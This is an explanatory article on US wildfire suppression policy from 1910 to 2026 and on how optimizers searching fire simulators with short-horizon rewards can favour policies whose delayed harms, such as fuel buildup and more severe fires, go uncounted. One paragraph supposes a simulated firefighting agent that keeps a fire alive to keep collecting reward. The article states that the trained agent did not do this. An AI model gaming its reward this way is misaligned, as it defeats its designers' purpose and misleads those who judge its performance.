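# Wildfire suppression and the delayed harms of optimizing short-term rewards in policy simulators

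## Policies, simulators and rewards: the basic ideas

Wildfire suppression is the work of containing or putting out a wildfire, from its discovery onward. For most of the twentieth century, US agencies tried to put out every unplanned fire as soon as possible, a policy called full suppression. This held down losses from year to year, but in many dry forests it also let burnable vegetation build up, and some later fires burned more intensely as a result. Computer scientists have since built forest simulators and used them to search for the best policy, and newer AI systems train on simulated fires. Such a search can lead to the same problem because an optimizer selects the policy with the best score. The score covers only the outcomes, years and simulated futures that its designers chose to include, so harms outside those limits don't affect which policy is selected, however large they are.

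### The choice to suppress or let burn

When lightning starts a fire in a national forest, the manager has to decide whether to fight it. Fighting it costs money now. Letting it burn may destroy timber or houses and fills nearby towns with smoke, but it also removes fuel that would otherwise feed a later fire. *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC* (McGregor, Houtman and colleagues, 2017) reduces the decision to these two options for part of the Deschutes National Forest in Oregon, and its setting is simple enough to introduce the standard terms.

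The *state* describes the vegetation, fuel, terrain and weather at the moment of decision, and where the lightning struck. The *action* is to suppress the fire or let it burn. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Examples are "suppress everything" and "suppress unless heavy rain is due within eight days". After the manager acts, the fire runs its course, the forest changes, and a *reward function* turns the outcome into a number, for instance by counting the firefighting bill and the value of the burned timber as losses. The decision therefore affects the forest in which the next fire starts. This is a Markov decision process if the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance.

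To compare policies, the optimizer needs one number for a whole future. The usual choice is the expected discounted return:

$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ under the policy $\pi$, and $h$ is the *horizon*, the length of simulated time over which rewards count. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by $\gamma$, the third by $\gamma^2$, and so on. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything the manager cannot control, such as where lightning strikes and how hard the wind blows. The best policy is the one with the highest $V_\pi$.

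The horizon excludes all rewards after a set step, while the discount factor gradually reduces the weight of later rewards. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls $1/(1-\gamma)$ the "effective horizon", a rough measure of how far ahead rewards still matter. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the effective horizon is 20 steps, and a reward 100 steps away keeps about 0.6% of its original weight. The length of time this covers depends on the step, which may represent a year, one lightning fire or a moment in the fighting of a single fire.

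Forest economists usually start from a yearly *discount rate* instead. Houtman, Montgomery and colleagues (2013), in *Allowing a wildfire to burn*, followed Forest Service practice and used 4% a year after inflation. At that rate a loss of $1 million fifty years from now counts as about $135,000 today. They wrote the value of a forest over $T$ years as

$$v = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} e^{-it}\,(r_t - c_t) \;+\; e^{-iT}\,V_T(s_T)$$

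where $i$ is the discount rate, $r_t$ is the value that the landscape yields in year $t$ (their $r$ leaves out the firefighting bill), $c_t$ is the cost of suppression in that year, and $V_T(s_T)$ is the value of the forest left standing at the end. The last term is easy to overlook. Without it, a forest choked with fuel in the final year scores the same as a healthy one.

The manager should let a fire burn if $v$ is higher with the fire than without it. Houtman and colleagues divide that difference into a present part and a later part. The present part is the money saved on firefighting minus the extra damage from letting the fire burn. The later part is the change in damage from subsequent fires, in the cost of fighting them, and in the condition of the forest at the end of the period counted. A manager who weighs only the present part has a *suppression-style objective*, which counts the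 visible near-term losses but omits how suppression makes later losses larger.

### Simulators, surrogates and what it means to optimize against them

A *policy simulator* is a computer model that simulates the consequences of a policy so that people can compare policies before using one. Forest managers need simulators because they can't repeat the same century under a different policy. *Factoring Exogenous State for Model-Free Monte Carlo* (McGregor, Houtman and colleagues, 2017) describes the simulator for the Oregon forest. For each fire, it takes in a detailed map of the landscape, the point of ignition, the weather over time and the decision to fight the fire or not. It returns a new map, along with the fire's duration, the area burned, the timber lost and the cost. Between fires, it grows the trees and adds fuel. The map has about a million cells with 13 variables each, and simulating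 one century can take up to seven hours.

That is far too slow for a search. The optimization study scored each candidate policy by averaging 30 simulated centuries, which could take 210 hours of computing with the full simulator. The researchers therefore built a *surrogate model*, a fast approximation of a slow simulator. Their surrogate is a large table of episodes from earlier runs of the full simulator. To simulate a new policy, the program finds the stored landscape most like the current one, takes the weather stored with it, applies the new policy's decision, looks up the full simulator's result for that decision, and moves to the resulting landscape. It repeats these steps until the century ends.

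The table works because a decision to fight a fire doesn't affect the weather or where lightning strikes next, so the program can swap one year's weather for another's. But each decision does change the vegetation, and that change persists. A quantity that changes over years and affects later losses is called a *slow variable*. In a forest, the main slow variable is fuel.

A program that optimizes against a surrogate repeatedly proposes a policy, scores it on the surrogate, and uses the scores so far to choose what to try next. During this search, it gets no feedback from the real forest or the people who live near it. It returns the policy that is best according to the surrogate's predictions and the reward function's definition of what is good.

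### How fire reaches the treetops

The National Weather Service's *Glossary of Wildland Fire Terms* defines *surface fuels* as loose material on the ground, such as needles, twigs, cones and fallen logs, together with grasses, low shrubs and tree seedlings. *Ladder fuels* fill the gap between the ground and the canopy, so flames can climb. A *crown fire* moves through the tops of trees or shrubs more or less independently of the fire below, although a surface fire usually starts it, according to the US Forest Service's *Glossary*. Houtman and colleagues write that frequent mild fires used to clear both surface and ladder fuels from dry ponderosa pine forests. *Fuel accumulation* is the build-up of these fuels when people keep fire out.

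*Initial attack* is the work of the first crews to arrive at a fire. Houtman and colleagues say it succeeds on about 98% of the ignitions that crews fight in the northern Rockies and the eastern Cascades, and that most escapes happen in weather that dries the fuel and spreads fire quickly. A *prescribed fire* is one that managers light on purpose, often to reduce fuel, under a written plan and conditions set in advance. A *managed wildfire* starts by itself, and managers watch it and let it burn within limits for its benefits.

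### The argument in four premises

The case against a suppression-style objective runs as follows.

1. The objective counts mainly near-term losses.
2. The actions that score well under it change a slow variable.
3. That change raises later *tail losses*, meaning rare losses far larger than the usual ones.
4. By the time those losses appear, reversal has become costly. This is *lock-in*: the policy's own effects have made it more expensive to change than it was at the start.

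If all four hold, an optimizer can select a policy that looks good for decades but leaves the forest and its managers worse off than a policy it rejected would have.

Near-term objectives are common in current AI work on firefighting. Most of it uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward. Çakır, Darvariu and colleagues (2025), in *JaxWildfire*, trained a simulated air tanker on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The tanker lost points at every step in proportion to the number of burning cells and gained 10 for putting the fire out completely. Burned cells stay burned in their simulator, so no forest grows back and no fuel can accumulate. Mathur, Manjunath and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Wildfire Prediction and Reinforcement Learning for Helitack Suppression*, rewarded a simulated helicopter for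 extinguishing cells and staying near the flames, and penalized it for burnt area and for inaction. They set $\gamma$ at 0.95 per step, and their example fire lasted 410 steps under the trained agent. In *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering* (2025), an agent directs a whole firefighting fleet in a scenario modeled on the Palisades fire of January 2025, and its reward depends on the damage done during that one fire.

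None of this is a fault in a tool for directing aircraft at a fire that someone has already decided to fight. Burnt area is a *proxy reward*, a measurable score used in place of what people value, and it is a fairly good one within a single fire. It would cause problems if an agency used it to decide, over fifty years, which fires to fight.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. For example, an objective need not be short-sighted. The Oregon simulator covers a hundred years and includes fuel growth, and the framework of Houtman and colleagues explicitly includes later fires in its objective.

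Suppression may also have little effect on the slow variable, fuel. The Forest Service sorts landscapes by how often they burned historically, from every few years to less than once in two centuries. Where fires came 200 or more years apart, a century of successful firefighting has prevented less than one fire on the typical plot, so the fuel there may be close to its natural level.

Suppression can also change the fuel without leading to larger losses later. In a few of the futures that Houtman and colleagues simulated, burned land grew back into small, quick-burning vegetation, and the next fire cost more to fight than if crews had suppressed the original one. Even when suppression does increase later losses, it is the wrong choice only if those losses outweigh what it saves in the meantime. For most of the fires they simulated at their Oregon site, a rough estimate of the timber lost by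 letting the fire burn exceeded the savings on future firefighting, though they describe that estimate as an upper bound. So an objective that omits a real delayed effect of suppression can still favor the right action.

Lock-in would also not occur if thinning and prescribed fire were cheap and quick, because a manager could fight every fire for decades, notice the fuel building up, and then clear it. Houtman and colleagues report that cost limits how fast this work can go, but how severe that limit is remains an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a lot between forests.

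### Two problems that look similar

A suppression-style objective differs from a forecasting error because it causes harm even when the simulator's predictions are right. If a simulator spreads fire too slowly, its predictions are wrong, and better data will improve them. But even if it predicts the growth of fuel accurately, year by year, that growth won't affect the optimizer's choice of policy if the score leaves out fuel and its later effects.

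The Oregon optimization study contains a clear case of estimation error for comparison. The surrogate's scores for the winning policies all came out too high, because a search over noisy scores tends to pick policies that were partly lucky. The researchers checked by running each winner at least 50 times on the full simulator, and the surrogate's estimates fell within the middle half of those results. More runs can correct for luck. They cannot put back a loss that the reward leaves out. (The line is less sharp for very rare fires. Thirty simulated centuries may happen to contain none of the worst ones, and then the omission lies in the sample, where more runs would help.)

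The other related problem is an agent that deliberately games its score. In the study by Mathur and colleagues, the helicopter agent is rewarded for extinguishing cells and for staying close to the fire, so it might in principle keep a small fire alive to go on collecting rewards, although the penalties for fire growth and burnt area work against that. In the published comparison, the trained agent behaved as intended, with 1,529 cells burned, compared with 4,931 under a simple rule that dropped water without regard to where the fire was. An agent that deliberately games its score knowingly departs from what its designers wanted, whereas a full-suppression policy puts out fires because its designers asked for that. Searching the agent's reasoning for concealment would reveal none, because the designers left the delayed harms out of the reward function.

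## What US fire agencies aimed for, from 1910 to 2026

Each US fire agency told its staff what to aim for and published figures on how they had done. Together, the instructions and figures acted as a reward function, though no agency wrote its fire policy as a formula. The instructions changed several times after 1910, while the figures changed much less. For most of the period, the main figures have been acres burned, fires caught early and money spent.

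### The 1910 fires and the case for light burning

In August 1910, fires along the Montana-Idaho border burned more than 3 million acres in about 36 hours. The "Big Burn" killed at least 85 people and destroyed five towns (Chaney, Alonzo and colleagues, 2026, *Brave new world of wildland firefighting has changed under Trump administration*). The Forest Service was five years old and had barely begun to fight fires, so decades of suppression can't have caused the disaster. The agency's leaders concluded that crews had to reach fires while they were small. From then on they judged their work mainly by the number of fires, the acres burned, the timber lost and the cost.

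Some timber owners and ranchers in northern California instead wanted to burn the forest floor every few years, as Indigenous people there had long done, to keep brush and litter from building up. They called this *light burning*. Most professional foresters opposed it, and some mocked it as "Paiute forestry". They objected partly because even a mild fire kills seedlings, which they saw as the next century's timber. In the early 1920s, a committee of foresters and landowners in California examined the practice and rejected it, citing its cost and the damage to young trees.

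The foresters did consider the long term, counting the slow growth of young trees as a benefit of keeping fire out. But in a dry pine forest those young trees are also ladder fuel, which the agency's accounts left out. A few foresters changed their minds. Aldo Leopold, who worked for the Forest Service in the Southwest, wrote against light burning in 1920, but by 1924 he was arguing that fires had once kept the brush of southern Arizona in check.

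### The 10 a.m. rule

In the 1920s, Forest Service economists proposed that the agency spend on firefighting up to the point where the total of firefighting costs and fire losses was smallest. To apply that standard, a manager has to estimate what each fire would destroy. *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly* (Bellisle and Brown, 2026) dates the 10 a.m. rule to 1935. That rule did not require managers to estimate losses. Crews had to control every fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. If they missed the deadline, they aimed for 10 a.m. the next day, and so on until they succeeded. The hour made sense because fires usually spread fastest in the afternoon heat and wind.

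A supervisor could easily check whether a crew had met the deadline without knowing anything about the forest. For the same reason, a fire in remote wilderness had the same deadline as one above a town. The standard took no account of what a fire would have destroyed, what good it might have done, or how much fuel remained after crews put it out.

At first, crews could not come close to meeting this goal. By the start of the Second World War the country had more than 8,000 lookout towers, and from 1940 smokejumpers parachuted to fires far from roads. New roads and vehicles helped more. In 1944 the Forest Service began the Smokey Bear advertising campaign, which taught the public that all forest fires were harmful.

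The results were excellent by the agency's own measure. In the usual national figures, burned area fell from about 30 million acres a year in the 1930s to between 2 and 5 million by the 1960s. The size of that drop is doubtful, since agencies compiled the early records differently and much of the 1930s acreage was in the South, where rural people often burned the woods on purpose. Still, an official who looked only at acres burned would have seen about thirty years of improvement and no reason to change the policy.

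### After 1978: choosing which fires to fight

The pressure to change came largely from ecologists. In the 1960s, researchers realized that California's giant sequoias had stopped reproducing because they need fire to do so, and a board advising the Interior Secretary urged the government to manage national parks as whole ecosystems. In 1968, the National Park Service changed its policy to let some fires burn within set areas. Chaney and colleagues report that the Forest Service allowed exceptions to the 10 a.m. rule from 1971 and abandoned it in 1978. Its managers could then base their response on the plan for each piece of land, which allowed them to let lightning fires burn in wilderness and some backcountry.

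The benefit they hoped for sometimes appeared within a few years. In 1996 managers let a fire burn in Oregon's Mill Creek Wilderness. Four years later the Hash Rock Fire burned through almost all the rest of the wilderness but went out where it reached the 1996 burn.

The new policy nevertheless applied to few fires. The four Interior Department agencies that fight fires have extinguished 98% of those they handle, according to Bellisle and Brown. Bobbie Scopa, a firefighter for 45 years, told Chaney and colleagues that the Forest Service puts out more than 95% of its fires. Some of the remaining fires escaped despite a full effort, so managers let an even smaller share burn on purpose. Managers also gave up this option in bad years. Johanna Nosal, a former Forest Service forester, said that nearly every administration she worked under had at least one year without managed fires. Forest Service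 leaders restricted the practice nationally in 2012 and 2021, both times in the middle of a hard season.

Safety became a more explicit aim after 1994, when the South Canyon Fire in Colorado killed 14 firefighters. The 1995 federal fire policy put the safety of firefighters and the public first, but it also called for fire to play its natural role as far as possible. The agencies' written objectives now included the condition of the forest.

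The headline national total of acres burned still counts an acre where a mild fire cleared out the undergrowth the same as an acre where every tree died. A manager who lets a fire burn therefore makes the year's total look worse, even if the fire does what the manager hoped.

Federal spending on suppression also rose. Chaney and colleagues report that it passed $2 billion in 2017, six times its level in the 1990s. Federal tallies, which don't adjust for inflation, put it at about $240 million in 1985 and $4.4 billion in 2021. These totals don't show how much of the spending comes from fires that earlier suppression made harder to fight. Drought, warming and the spread of houses into forests also raise costs, and separating these causes requires comparing forests with different fire histories.

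### Fires that managers lit or let burn

Opponents of managed and prescribed fire can cite several disasters. In 1988, fires burned 1.4 million acres in and around Yellowstone National Park. Park managers at first let some of the lightning fires burn, then fought them all from late July. But one of the largest, the North Fork Fire, started with a discarded cigarette outside the park, and crews fought it from the beginning. A federal review team reaffirmed the principle of letting natural fires burn in parks and wilderness, but found that managers needed clearer criteria for when to do so and that agencies needed to cooperate better. Agencies restarted their natural fire programs slowly after the review.

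In May 2000 the Park Service lit a prescribed fire at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico. The fire, which became known as the Cerro Grande Fire, escaped and burned into the town of Los Alamos, where more than 400 families lost their homes. Federal investigators found that staff had underestimated how complex the burn was, that nobody had reviewed the plan properly, and that the crew had too little backup. They considered the federal policy on prescribed fire sound if people followed it.

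The Hermits Peak Fire of 2022 is harder to blame on carelessness. It began as a Forest Service prescribed burn in northern New Mexico, escaped the day crews lit it, and later merged with a second fire, which had smoldered since January in debris piles the agency had burned. The combined fire burned more than 341,000 acres and hundreds of homes, and was the largest in the state's recorded history. The agency's review found that the crew had largely followed an approved plan, but that the land was much drier than they had understood. Some had also felt pressure to complete the burn. The Forest Service stopped prescribed burning for 90 days, and Congress set aside nearly $4 billion that year to compensate the victims.

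Lightning started the Dragon Bravo Fire on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon on July 4, 2025. For the first week, managers tried to confine it within a chosen area instead of putting it out at once. Then strong winds drove it past their lines, and it destroyed the historic Grand Canyon Lodge and dozens of other buildings. It eventually burned about 145,000 acres. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, called for an independent investigation of the decision not to attack it harder at the start.

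The reviews of the first three fires mostly faulted how people carried out the policy, though readers may want to discount that a little because the government was reviewing its own programs. The Forest Service also reported in 2022 that more than 99.8% of its prescribed burns go as planned. That figure is reassuring about a typical burn, but it doesn't measure how large the losses are when one escapes. Letting fires burn can also cause rare but very large losses, and a fair comparison with full suppression has to include them. It is easier to hold someone responsible for losses from lighting a fire or letting it burn than for losses from suppression. Investigators can name the crew that lit the Hermits Peak Fire, but not the crew that put out a small fire in 1955 and so left the fuel for a large one. As Scopa said of lighting a fire or choosing not to fight one, "you own every bad thing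 that can happen", and the fear of blame is one reason suppression is hard to give up.

### The return of full suppression

US Forest Service Chief Tom Schultz narrowed the use of managed wildfire in two steps. In his *Chief's Letter of Intent for the 2025 Wildfire Year*, dated May 20, 2025, he asked for aggressive initial attack and wrote that there might be "very limited opportunities" to use natural ignitions to reduce later fires. Regional foresters and national headquarters would have to share the risk of any such decision. In his *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent*, dated April 28, 2026, he put every unplanned ignition on national forest land under "a full suppression strategy".

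Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins, whose department includes the Forest Service, followed with a memorandum the next day. In USDA's *Secretary of Agriculture Issues 2026 Wildfire Readiness Memorandum* (2026), she presented full suppression as a strategy the department was continuing. In the memorandum, she also told the Forest Service to work on removing barriers to prescribed fire and to modernize its performance measures for fuel reduction. The new measures could matter a good deal if they track how much fuel is left and not just how many acres crews have treated.

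The Interior Department changed both its organization and its instructions. President Trump had ordered the two departments to consolidate their fire programs in June 2025, after the Los Angeles fires that January. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's order of January 12, 2026, *Establishment of the U.S. Wildland Fire Service*, combined the fire programs of the Bureau of Land Management, the National Park Service, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which together manage more than 500 million acres. The order put the new service in charge of decisions on suppression and response but did not require full suppression. In a memorandum of April 8, Burgum told senior staff to start the season with "the presumption of a full suppression strategy", as Richards (2026) reported in *Burgum's wildfire mandate*.

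Brian Fennessy, who heads the Wildland Fire Service, told Chaney and colleagues that land managers used to have the final say on whether to let a fire burn for its benefits, and that fire officials now have it. A later secretary could withdraw the April memorandum in a day, but the reorganization may remain, leaving the decision with people whose job is to fight fires. The administration also wanted to move the Forest Service's firefighters into the new service. Congress refused to fund the move for 2026 and asked for a feasibility study, according to OPB's *As potentially significant season kicks off* (2026). The study is due in February 2027.

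Schultz denies that this revives the 10 a.m. rule, since the Forest Service has set no deadline. Under his letter, the people at the fire also still choose the tactics, and may attack the flames directly or fall back to a better line. The agency's underlying policies still permit managed wildfire, so the 2026 letter suspends the option without repealing it. But in 2026, as in 1935, the goal was to put out even a lightning fire in remote wilderness.

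### The officials' case

Schultz's main argument, which he made in testimony to a House subcommittee on July 22, is that keeping fires small protects firefighters and communities and saves money. In his 2025 letter, he also argues that crews who finish with a fire quickly spend less time exposed to it and are ready for the next one. This matters most when many fires burn at once. A managed wildfire may need watching for weeks, and if it escapes in August it will compete for crews with fires already threatening towns.

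He and his colleagues accept that forests need fire, and the 2026 letter calls it "a natural and necessary part of our landscapes". They think people should reduce fuel by thinning and by burning at times they choose, rather than relying on fires that lightning starts in a dry July. In his written testimony, *Statement of Tom Schultz* (2026), Schultz reported fuel treatments on about 3.3 million acres in fiscal year 2025 and set a target of 3.6 million for 2026.

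Officials also point to the weather. Burgum justified the 2026 approach by saying that under that year's conditions a small fire could grow explosively if crews let it get established (Richards, 2026, *Trump's fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn*). Fennessy replied to his critics, "Tell me where in the West you want to put fire on the ground?" Supporters of the new service expect a shorter chain of command, less duplication and more equal pay. Officials in Utah, Nevada and Wyoming told Chaney and colleagues that the change had caused few problems on the ground. Luke Mayfield, a founder of the advocacy group Grassroots Wildland Firefighters, thinks that consolidation will serve firefighters better but that much work remains.

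Finally, they cite results from 2025. National forests had more fire starts that year than in any year since 2016, but Schultz reported that the area burned there was close to half the ten-year average, almost a million acres less. Initial attack succeeded more often than in any of the previous 12 years.

The argument from weather seems to me the strongest for a single dangerous summer.

It supports suspending managed wildfire in a drought, but not extending the ban to cool, wet years, when letting a fire burn is safest. The plan to replace natural fire with treatment also depends on treating enough land. Nosal, who spent 15 years thinning forests, said that prescribed fire will never "scratch the surface" of the acreage that needs to burn. Scopa estimated that federal agencies would need another 30,000 to 40,000 firefighters to attempt full suppression, and would still fail. The Forest Service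 had about 11,800 firefighters in July 2026.

The figures in Schultz's testimony also show that the agency now counts fire starts, acres burned, success in initial attack, acres treated, firefighters hired and timber sold. He gave no figure for the fuel left where crews put fires out, or for how severely the burned acres burned. The closest figure is acres treated, which measures the work done rather than the condition of the forest afterwards.

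### The 2026 season

The season started early, after a winter with little snow. By about May 1, fires had burned 1.85 million acres across the country, nearly twice the ten-year average for that date, according to Eos' *Most of the U.S. West Will Face Above Normal Wildfire Risk*. On July 18 the country went to Preparedness Level 5, the highest level, and stayed there through August. The National Interagency Fire Center (2026) reported help from active-duty soldiers and from Australia and New Zealand. Even so, commanders' requests for crews and engines went unfilled.

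By the end of October, 67,640 fires had burned 9.3 million acres, 146% of the ten-year average, according to the center's figures reported in My Radio Place's *Over 9.3 Million Acres of Forest Burned Across the Country*. In early September, *NPR's wildfire correspondent on one of the Western U.S.'s worst wildfire seasons* (Siegler, 2026) described the total to that point as the most in more than a decade. More than 10 million acres burned in each of 2015, 2017 and 2020, so 2026 was a very bad year but, through October, not a national record.

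Oregon's 2026 fire season burned a record area. OPB's *Fewer fires, record damage* (2026) reported that 2.1 million acres had burned by late October, with 56 homes destroyed and firefighting costs above $235 million. In November, KEPW – Whole Community News' *Record-breaking fire season comes to a close* (2026) reported a later count from the state's forestry department of more than 2.5 million acres across all jurisdictions. Both totals exceed the previous record of 1.9 million acres, set in 2024. Oregon had fewer fires than usual, 1,813 against an average of about 2,100, so the number of ignitions can't explain the damage.

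In late June, flames overran five members of a helicopter crew fighting fires in western Colorado. Three died within days, and a fourth, Nathan Matthews, died on July 24, according to NPR's *When tragedy strikes, America's wildland firefighters ask* (2026). Later deaths included a helicopter pilot in Colorado and, in Oregon, a bulldozer operator and a firefighter clearing dangerous trees. Siegler reported seven wildland firefighters dead by September 6. *In lives and homes, 2026 wildfire season exacted a high toll* (Woodhouse, 2026) put the season's toll at twenty by October 16. The two counts may cover different kinds of workers.

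Critics asked whether full suppression had endangered the Colorado crew. Timothy Ingalsbee, a former federal firefighter, wanted to know what was at risk that justified fighting the fire at all. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked investigators to examine the suppression directive and the new service's structure. Fennessy called the suggestion that the reorganization had contributed to the deaths "ludicrous." The investigation was still open in August. The deaths alone don't show whether full suppression endangered the crew, because crews also died under every earlier policy.

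The season's acreage is also a poor test of the 2026 directives. Nearly a fifth of it had burned by about May 1, within weeks of the April instructions. Drought covered almost 57% of the country by the end of August. Much of the land that burned in eastern Oregon and Washington was rangeland, where the argument about overgrown pine forest doesn't directly apply. Any fuel that crews kept from burning in 2026 will affect later seasons far more than it affected that year's.

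Neither the low acreage burned in 2025 nor the high acreage burned in 2026, under stricter instructions, proves whether aggressive suppression works. About 5 million acres burned nationally in 2025, compared with a ten-year average of 7.6 million and nearly 9 million in 2024, according to Utility Dive (2026). The decline was uneven, and The Spokesman-Review reported that fires in Washington state had burned nearly as much land as the year before.

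## How putting out fires can make later fires worse

Suppression can make later fires worse in two ways. First, fuel accumulates over decades and makes the fire that finally escapes burn more fiercely, so a policy simulator has to model decades of forest growth before this affects its results. Second, *suppression bias* has an immediate effect. Crews can put out mild fires much more easily than extreme ones, so most of the land that still burns does so in extreme fires, even if the amount of fuel never changes. This effect appears in the first simulated season, as long as the designers measure how severely the land burned as well as how much of it burned.

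*Fire severity* is how much of the vegetation a fire kills, while *fire intensity* is how much heat it gives off. In a high-severity fire, most or all of the trees die. Suppression can reduce the area burned while raising the average severity, so whether fires get "worse" depends on which is measured.

### How fuel builds up without surface fires

In many dry pine forests, frequent fires used to keep the next fire mild. A surface fire often wounds an old tree without killing it, and the growth rings around the scar date the fire to the year. *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* (Wion, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) uses scars from 110 sites to reconstruct the fire history of the Jemez Mountains in northern New Mexico. Between 1508 and 1899, fires large enough to scar at least a tenth of the sites came about every three years, and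 the longest gap was 12 years. Each one burned dead wood and killed small trees. The old pines survived because they have thick bark and their lowest branches are high off the ground. Grass grew in the open spaces between them and carried the next fire.

Without those fires, the forest changes step by step:

1. Needles, twigs and fallen branches pile up, because they rot slowly in a dry climate.
2. Seedlings that a surface fire would have killed survive. Many are firs and cedars, which grow well in shade and resist fire less than pines do.
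3. Over several decades these young trees grow into ladder fuels.
4. When a fire does start, the extra surface fuel produces longer flames. They reach the low branches of the young trees and climb.
5. The canopy is now denser too, so in a strong wind the fire can spread from crown to crown. Thick bark doesn't protect a pine whose needles are burning.

A long-running experiment in California's mixed-conifer forest began on land that had already gone through the first three steps. According to *The national Fire and Fire Surrogate study*, fires burned there at a median interval of 4.7 years between 1750 and 1900. By the time researchers started work, the site had dense trees, heavy surface fuel, and more firs and incense-cedar.

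The Jemez Mountains have gone through all five. After 1899, 78 years passed before the next significant fire. Between 1995 and 2024, high-severity fire removed the forest from about 151,000 acres, a quarter of the landscape. The 2011 Las Conchas Fire alone burned more than 100,000 acres at high severity. Wion and colleagues report that patches of high-severity fire there were historically smaller than about 740 acres.

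However, this process began before the Forest Service was founded in 1905. The last of the old large fires burned in 1899. By then, sheep and cattle had eaten the grass that carried surface fires, and settlement had ended much of the burning by Indigenous people. Ecologists call all of these causes together "fire exclusion." Suppression kept fire out during the twentieth century, when the grass might otherwise have recovered and lightning would have kept starting fires, but it was not the only cause of the gap.

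### Why the fires that escape are the extreme ones

Crews contain nearly all wildfires while they are small. Agencies estimate that they put out 98% of wildfires before they reach 100 acres (Avitt, 2022, *The 98% Suppression Rate*). In the Pacific Northwest in 2025, the US Forest Service kept 98.9% of fires from growing large, which it credited to favorable weather and early use of aircraft. Using Forest Service records, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) report in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* that, over the longer run, crews contain 97–99% of US fires before they reach 300 acres. They also report that the largest 1% of fires account for 98% of the area burned.

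The 1 or 2% of fires that escape mostly burn in hot, dry, windy weather, when flames are too intense for crews to approach. Putting out the milder fires therefore raises the average severity of those that still burn, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a forest would have 90 mild fires of 100 acres each, with a tenth of the land burning at high severity, and 10 extreme fires of 1,000 acres each, with half burning at high severity. If nobody fights them, 19,000 acres burn, 31% of them severely. If crews immediately put out 95% of the mild fires and none of the extreme ones, only 10,450 acres burn, but 48% of them burn severely.

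The fuel and the extreme fires are the same in both cases. The severe share rose because suppression prevented about 7,700 acres of mild burning, even though the number of severely burned acres fell slightly, from 5,900 to 5,045. So in this example, suppression bias makes the typical burned acre worse without making any particular fire worse. But the mild burning would have cleared out fuel, so losing it adds to the slower buildup of fuel.

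### Kreider and colleagues' simulation

Suppression bias cannot be measured cleanly in real forests because people suppress some fires in almost every landscape, even remote wilderness, and agencies keep little data on the small fires that crews put out quickly. Kreider and colleagues therefore simulated the same fires with and without firefighters.

Each run began with 1,000 ignitions, each with its own starting day in a 150-day fire season and its own sequence of daily wind and fuel moisture. The program calculated how fast each fire spread, whether it reached the crowns, how long its flames were, and how many trees it would kill. It rated severity from 0 (unburned) to 3, with anything above 2.25 counting as high.

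The program then simulated the fire from each ignition under five responses, with the weather unchanged. In one, nobody fought the fire. In the Moderate, High and Maximum responses, crews arrived after four hours, two hours and one hour, respectively. Their chance of stopping the fire fell as it grew larger and more intense. If it escaped, they could still slow its daily spread, but by less as intensity rose, until they had almost no effect. Maximum is the closest of these to the full suppression that US agencies ordered in 2026. In the fifth response, called Progressive, crews made no initial attack. They left low-intensity fire mostly alone and concentrated on more intense fire, unless it was too intense to fight.

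To separate the bias from the effects of fuel and climate, the researchers ran the experiment twice. They first varied the dryness of the air across 25 levels while holding fuel constant, then varied fuel across 25 levels while holding dryness constant. Each half contained 5 million simulated fires over 40 repetitions. No simulated fire changed the fuel for any later one, so at any given level of fuel and dryness, only suppression could cause a difference between the responses.

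Under Maximum suppression, the share of a fire that burned at high severity was on average more than twice as large as with no suppression. Mean severity rose by 0.21 points averaged across the dryness levels and by 0.22 points averaged across the fuel levels. The researchers calculated that unsuppressed fires would take 102 years to become that much more severe, either from further drying under a high-emissions climate scenario or from further fuel accumulation. Progressive suppression had a smaller effect in the opposite direction, cutting the high-severity share by 17% across the dryness levels and 15% across the fuel levels.

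They also measured how fast burned area grew as conditions worsened. The table gives the number of years it took to double.

| Response | Doubling time as the climate dries | Doubling time as fuel builds up |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 39 years | 94 years |
| Maximum | 14 years | 19 years |
| Progressive | 44 years | 133 years |

The University of Montana's *New UM Study Reveals Unintended Consequences of Fire Suppression* reports that suppression made burned area grow three to five times faster but lowered the total. Maximum suppression keeps burned area very small in mild conditions but fails more often as conditions get worse, so the total rises steeply from a low starting point. People used to small fires may still find this steep rise harder to cope with than a larger total that rises slowly.

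The equivalence to a century also depends on the yearly rates the researchers assumed. If the climate dries more slowly than in their high-emissions scenario, the same increase in severity corresponds to more than 102 years of drying. Their fuel rate is an estimate of the yearly build-up of dead wood on the ground, but young trees growing into ladder fuel may matter more in a real forest, so the comparison may understate fuel accumulation.

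Several simplifications limit what the results show about real places. Every fire burned on the same uniform slope, with a single wind direction, continuous fuel, and no roads, lakes or old burns in its path. Unsuppressed fires could therefore grow for as long as the weather allowed, which probably exaggerates how much land would burn without firefighters. The simulation also assumed there were always enough crews, which isn't true in a bad season. And because fires didn't change the fuel available to later fires, the simulation leaves out fuel accumulation caused by suppression. Kreider and colleagues think this makes their estimate of suppression's total effect conservative. That seems right for severity in dry forests, where fuel accumulation would add to the bias.

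As a check, they compared simulated fire sizes with US records. Under Maximum suppression, the largest 1% of simulated fires made up 91% of the burned area, close to the 98% in the records. With no suppression, they made up 4%. The match is encouraging, but it concerns fire size rather than severity, and a few large fires can account for most of the burned area even without suppression. In a simulation of a Mediterranean landscape, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* found that large fires made up 82–85% of the burned area when nobody fought them. Strong suppression lowered that share and cut the total area burned by up to about 89%. How much suppression concentrates fire into a few extreme events evidently depends on the landscape and on how the modelers represent firefighting.

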